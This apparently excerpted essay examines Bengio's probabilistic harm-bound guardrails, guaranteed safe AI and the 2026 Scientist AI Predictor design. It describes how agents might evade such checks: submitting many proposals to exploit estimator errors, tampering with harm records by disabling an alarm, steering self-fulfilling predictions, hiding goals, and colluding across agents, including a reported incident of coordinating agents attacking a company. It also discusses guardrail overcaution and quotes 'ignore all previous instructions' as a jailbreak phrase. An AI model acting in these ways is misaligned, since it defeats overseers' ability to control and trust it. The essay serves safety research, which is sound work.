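With 1,024 equally likely theories, the proposition guarantees the bound with a probability of 1 − 1024α. This probability is above zero only if α is below about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. At the first step, when all the vectors are equally probable, α = 0.1 admits an arbitrary 10 of them. An α below 0.00097 admits all 1,024, so an arm must look safe even under the vector that makes it most likely to explode.

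Richer theories make the condition much harder to meet. Under Bengio's suggested prior of 2^−L, a true theory only 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, has a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰, and α has to be even smaller. The set then includes every theory that the data have not made extremely improbable, and one of those may well predict disaster. More data can shrink the set, but only by removing theories that predict different observations.

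A guarantee based on past results avoids the need for a prior. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding which actions a tool-using AI agent may carry out, takes its risk bound from a sample of earlier actions. If 1,000 independent examples at a fixed threshold showed no harm, the formula would put the average risk below 3.9% with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 1.5 million such examples. The bound covers the average risk of accepted actions, so a few may be much more dangerous. It also assumes that the examples resemble the actions the agent will propose in use. The approach is sensible for frequent, recoverable mistakes but not for catastrophes, because nobody can collect such a sample of them.

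### When the record of harm is wrong

The AI has to learn about harm from data that contain only what was recorded. Two theories could agree about everything except the meaning of H. In the first, H = 1 when harm occurs, and in the second, H = 1 when the record shows harm. As long as the recording works, both fit the data equally well, and the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If the recording ever fails, the data will favour the second theory, perhaps strongly. Careful labelling therefore cannot make the data favour the first theory. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne had found the same ambiguity in rewards.

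Suppose the second theory is five bits shorter than the first, and so 32 times as probable. An agent proposes to disable an alarm. This would certainly cause harm under the first theory and none under the second. The average probability of harm is 1/33, or about 3%, and data from a working alarm will not change it. The cautious rule with α = 0.01 keeps both theories in the set and rejects the action.

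Bengio and colleagues conclude that an AI could avoid the first act of tampering, and therefore all later ones, if the true theory counts tampering as harm. This case is one of the best arguments for the cautious rule, because averaging fails here even with unlimited data. But an accidental fault in the alarm would also count as evidence against the true theory, so it might remove the protection.

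### Overcaution

A guardrail that rejects every action satisfies every bound in the paper. Some simple theories may fit all the data and still predict that a harmless action is deadly. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that the agent could learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

Another remedy is to look for evidence before refusing. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate for long-lived AI agents that act on stored memories. The gate allows an action only if its expected loss and its probability of serious harm are both below set limits, and if acting would cause no more loss than abstaining. It also considers whether getting more information would be worthwhile. In the three-theory example, a check that ruled out C would leave A and B with posteriors of 2/3 and 1/3, and even the cautious estimate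 would fall to 2%. However, the gate averages over the posterior, so the other theories can still outweigh a correct one before anyone makes the check.

Because refusing to act can also be dangerous, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability of harm from acting with that from abstaining. Its guardrail scores an action by the difference in log-odds between the two, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). An action with a 10.2% risk scores only 0.02 if abstaining carries a 10% risk, but 4.7 if abstaining carries a 0.1% risk. The newer guarantee does not solve the problem of the outvoted theory, because the theorem concerns safety as measured by the posterior rather than by the true theory, and the paper leaves open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

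Overcaution also depends on how well the guardrail can recognise danger. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses a rule that reduces an action's usefulness score by λ times a warning signal from an overseer. If B is the largest advantage any action has over a safe default, and κ is the margin by which the signal separates harmful actions from that default, then λ = B/κ is enough to prevent harm. Doubling the margin halves this value. The result assumes that a safe default is always available, and it does not cover harms the overseer cannot detect, because κ is then zero.

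### Finding the cautious theory

Finding the alarming theory while the agent waits is still difficult, because the space of theories is far too large to list. Bengio's February post suggests sampling theories on the assumption that the action has caused harm. In the three-theory example, C has a posterior of 0.1, but its probability given harm is 0.09 / 0.102, so about 88% of the samples would be C. This method requires a network that has learned the conditional probabilities well, and such a network can miss modes.

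Failing to find a cautious theory does not prove that there is none. The post therefore mentions a stronger option, in which a neural network constructs a mathematical proof that no plausible theory puts the risk above the threshold. Bengio's collaborator David Dalrymple planned to explore this option.

A full theory of the world would also be too large to use for each decision. The 2024 paper expresses the hope that bounds can be based on partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, a network called the Explainer generates a few statements relevant to a question. A second network, the Predictor, estimates whether they are true, and the system averages the answers over several sets of statements. This makes the computation more manageable, but it returns to averaging and provides no bound based on the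 most alarming explanation.

Bengio had already suggested weighing all plausible interpretations of harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a more cautious version, in which a guardrail estimates the probability that an output violates at least one of them. This can make the guardrail more overcautious, since considering another interpretation can only raise the estimate.

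### Agents that exploit errors

All the propositions assume an exact posterior. A neural network's estimate of the probability of harm will sometimes be too low, and an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will accept may find those errors. If the estimator wrongly clears one in 1,000 dangerous proposals, an agent that submits 1,000 independent dangerous proposals has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. This is the same problem as with the two reward curves in the talk, except that the agent now exploits an estimate of harm.

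In *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, a seminar he gave after the paper, Bengio raised the possibility that training itself could create loopholes where a network is biased toward underestimating harm. The 2026 argument addresses part of this worry. If training never rewards a network for the consequences of its predictions, it does not directly push the network toward a coordinated pattern of underestimates. But the argument excludes adversarial queries, which could include a hostile agent's proposals.

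*AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding other, partly independent checks to such a guardrail. An agent would then have to find a proposal that gets past all of them. This helps less if the checks make similar errors, because checks that all overlook the same dangerous theory will fail together.

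## From the talk to guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI

A month before the talk, Bengio attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where he, David Dalrymple, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark realised how similar their research plans were. They and thirteen co-authors later named the shared idea guaranteed safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) define it as AI with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together. They think testing alone cannot provide such a guarantee. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day of the release.

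Bengio's proposal has a world model, a specification and a verifier, as would a safety system for a machine that makes DNA to order. For that machine, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease. The specification would forbid sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen, and the verifier would check that the risk of each order stays below a conservative limit.

| Component | Its job | In Bengio's proposal |
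|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what an AI's output would do to the world | All the theories, weighted by their posteriors |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | A description of harm and a threshold |
| Verifier | Shows how well the AI meets the specification, according to the world model | The estimated probability of harm, compared with the threshold |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. They put a learned posterior over theories at Level 2 of 5, the level for models that people can test by checking whether the models give enough probability to theories from the scientific literature. This test is close to the human standard in Bengio's February post. By their descriptions, an ordinary-language definition of harm that a neural network interprets is at Level 2 of 7.

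The strength of the guarantee depends mostly on the verifier. An estimate that converges to the right answer only with unlimited computation is at Level 6 of 10. Strong guarantees need at least Level 8, where one knows how much a finite computation has left uncovered. The definition of guaranteed safe AI still includes estimates that merely converge, so the talk's proposal qualifies as one of its weaker forms.

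### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the real world is too messy for strong guarantees. He says that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and that data is very hard to get. Dickson adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

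Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They concede that even with perfect knowledge of physics, a verifier could not determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. Their main answer is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand.

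They also argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would be impossible unless sufficiently accurate models of the world could exist. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs an accurate model of only one route to its goal, while a verifier has to cover every relevant effect of an action. They argue more convincingly in their last reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that the assumptions in a world model are at least written down where a regulator can dispute them.

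Dickson's objection weakens the case for formal proofs more than the case for Bengio's rule, which doesn't need complete laws of nature. When knowledge is missing, fewer theories can be ruled out, so the guardrail has to refuse more actions or rely more heavily on its prior. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had given Dalrymple and colleagues feedback on their paper, made a milder complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), a talk that FAR.AI published. He likes formal verification and values a portfolio of approaches, but thinks that a lot of papers substantially over-claim.

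Specifying harm is at least as hard as modelling the world. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who follows it. If developers substitute something easier to measure, an AI can exploit the difference between that measure and actual harm, just as it can exploit an imperfect reward. In their 2026 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that could withstand such exploitation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

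### What undecidability rules out

Franco and Gershenson (2026) raise a newer objection, from the theory of computation, in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They study agents that consist of a language model and a computer on which it can run programs. They count a program as dangerous if it behaves exactly like a given dangerous program, even if its code looks different. Suppose an agent runs a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe requires knowing whether the first program will finish. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general.

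Their theorem about guardrails shows that no algorithm can block all dangerous programs and nothing else. Bengio's guardrail would also block some harmless programs, so the theorem does not rule it out. They also prove that any checker that never wrongly certifies an agent as safe will fail to certify some harmless agent, even if the checker is allowed to give no verdict. So a guardrail that refuses when in doubt can avoid the contradiction, but it will sometimes be overcautious.

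Real computers are finite, and the question becomes decidable when memory, number size and running time are limited, though answering it may still take far too long. In the worst case, a checker that can only observe the agent's choices has to try every reachable state of its memory. For a memory of 20 binary entries, that means 1,048,595 observations. A probability estimate does not have to be right in every such case. Franco and Gershenson discuss several probabilistic definitions of safety but choose not to prove anything about them, and they expect the guarantees to be very weak in practice.

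Their result about groups of agents is more troubling for Bengio's plan. They construct two programs that are dangerous only in combination. One agent runs the first program and sends the output to another agent, which runs the second. A guardrail that checks only one of these programs will let it through, even if it can recognise every dangerous program perfectly. Estimating probabilities does not solve this, because the guardrail still has no information about the other program.

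*AI Safety* recounts a similar real incident from mid-2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to take tests independently exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software service. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A guardrail that evaluates single actions would need information about what the rest of the group was doing.

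### An AI with no stake in the answer

In the talk, Bengio described an AI that only explains as an incomplete solution, because defence requires an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025) made this kind of AI its central proposal, under the name Scientist AI. One part of Scientist AI proposes theories, and another answers questions by averaging over them. People could use it for research or as a guardrail for somebody else's agent.

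The plan then depends on the guardrail being honest. A network that predicts well may also have acquired goals, either by imitating human writing or by learning what people like to hear, and it may slant its answers to serve them. The 2024 harm bounds do not cover this case because they assume an exact posterior. The 2026 paper, written mostly by people who work at Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, is largely an attempt to address this problem.

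The new design centres on the Predictor network, Q, which gives a statement y in a context x the probability Q(y | x). A user might ask whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The training target is the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset.

**Claims and facts.** The dataset distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true". It records measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a claim made by a particular source at a particular time. For example, it may record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The Predictor then has to estimate whether that claim is true.

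Whenever someone claims X, the Explainer has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations for the claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has a 60% chance of being safe before its maker announces that it is. If the maker would say this about 95% of safe products and 90% of unsafe ones, the announcement raises the chance only to 61%. If the announcement came instead from an independent laboratory that would say this about 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, the chance would rise from 60% to 93%.

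Bengio and colleagues assume the Predictor will learn about facts this way, because a single fact can explain what many different people say. The network might instead learn to treat "X is true" as "sensible people say X", especially in subjects where the data contain few confirmed facts. They suggest checking for this with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about the claim or the fact. A developer would also have to train the Predictor from scratch, because the design does not start from an existing language model.

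Training must never reward the Predictor for what its predictions cause. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. The rule forbids reinforcement learning, and it also forbids developers from choosing between two versions of the network by how well each performed after release. They may record what happened and add it to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers without being rewarded for causing them.

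Accuracy alone is not enough here, because some predictions are self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues imagine a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If the Predictor announces a probability of "up" between 25% and 75%, that becomes the real probability. A Predictor with the goal of getting the number to 10 could announce 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above, and its probabilities would always be correct.

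Their formal condition, consequence-invariance, is meant to exclude such preferences. Let σ be any way of exchanging possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping up and down. The training objective J must not care about the exchange:

J(Q) = J(σQ).

The rest of the training process must have the same symmetry. In the example, a Predictor with this symmetry cannot steer towards 10 from everywhere, because it would have to steer just as strongly towards −10. It could still steer towards zero, because the swap leaves zero unchanged. A half-trained network may violate the condition, which the exact posterior always satisfies. When several answers would be self-fulfilling, ordinary code outside the network chooses among them by rules that people can audit.

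**Withholding answers.** This outside code, the scaffold, also contains the guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the number and returns "noprediction". The same check can apply to an agent's actions. For example, before an agent installs a software patch, the Predictor could estimate the chance that the patch will interrupt an essential service.

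LawZero expects the usual tricks against chatbots to be much less effective on the Predictor, which would treat "ignore all previous instructions" merely as something somebody wrote. LawZero says this needs more study.

### The chance of training a dangerous Predictor

Even if nothing in training rewards harm, training might still stumble on a harmful network. Theorem 5.26 of the 2026 paper bounds the probability of this. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. At every step of training,

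P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are still random. C_bad is a limit on how much training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors in a band. The numbers in this table are invented, with C_bad set to 50.

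| Band | Dangerous before training | Dangerous after training, at most | Chance that training ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 1 in a million | 50 in a million | 10% |
| Low loss | 4 in a million | 200 in a million | 90% |

R_shell is 4 in a million, so the bound is 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000. The actual probability is at most 185 in a million, which is the average of the third column weighted by the fourth. The proof is essentially that an average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. If C_bad were 250,000, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative.

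The inequality is proved, but safety depends on both factors being small, and Bengio and colleagues have only arguments for that.

They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, over 100 critical turns each. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction 10^−20,000 of Predictors would make all 10,000 errors.

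They warn that the theorem does not assume independence, and the example shows how much difference independence makes. A network might make all 10,000 errors for one reason, such as a general failure to recognise slow manipulation. If one network in a thousand had that blind spot, R_shell would be at least 0.001. The underlying problem, which they acknowledge in their appendix, is that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises.

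The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariance. Training does not directly select for dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident, through some feature that also affects the loss. Researchers could test for such features by checking whether gradients or other signals available to the optimiser predict which networks are dangerous.

R_shell is harder to measure because random networks almost never predict well, so sampling them would reveal very little about the low-loss bands where training is supposed to end. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

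Even if training succeeds completely and the Predictor equals the posterior, the system still needs another assumption, that many individually acceptable answers do not add up to an unacceptable risk. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and these effects added up, a risk of 0.01% would become 69%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume, for each use, that the combined risk stays acceptable.

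The 2024 bound limits the probability, under the true theory, that one action causes harm. The 2026 bound covers a Predictor's whole deployment and allows for imperfect training, but it measures danger only by the posterior.

### What the new guarantee leaves out

The theorem does not cover accidental, uncoordinated errors caused by too little data or computing power. It also does not cover people misusing accurate answers, hazards about which the data contain too little information, or datasets designed to steer the results. It applies to one Predictor at a time, so it does not establish what happens when several interact.

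It also does not address the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. This is a large omission, because the defensive AI that Bengio wanted in the talk would have to be such an agent.

Another problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described in 2021. A network may internally represent something that its answers do not reveal. For example, it might compute that an action is dangerous and still output a low risk estimate.

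Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's statements are in ordinary language, so people can inspect the reasons behind an answer. A plausible explanation that does not support its conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. They admit that this works only for knowledge the system can put into words. A hidden goal could survive in the rest of the network, but they argue that it could do serious harm only by causing coordinated errors, and that such errors are rare. The reply therefore depends on the same unproved claims about C_bad and R_shell.

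The 2026 paper sets requirements for separating claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm for doing so and does not test a trained Predictor. In its own explanation, LawZero uses toy examples and says the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. Bengio and colleagues suggest that early evidence could come from fine-tuning an existing language model on the new kind of data and checking whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. They acknowledge support from public bodies, including Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and from private funders such as the Gates Foundation and Schmidt Futures.
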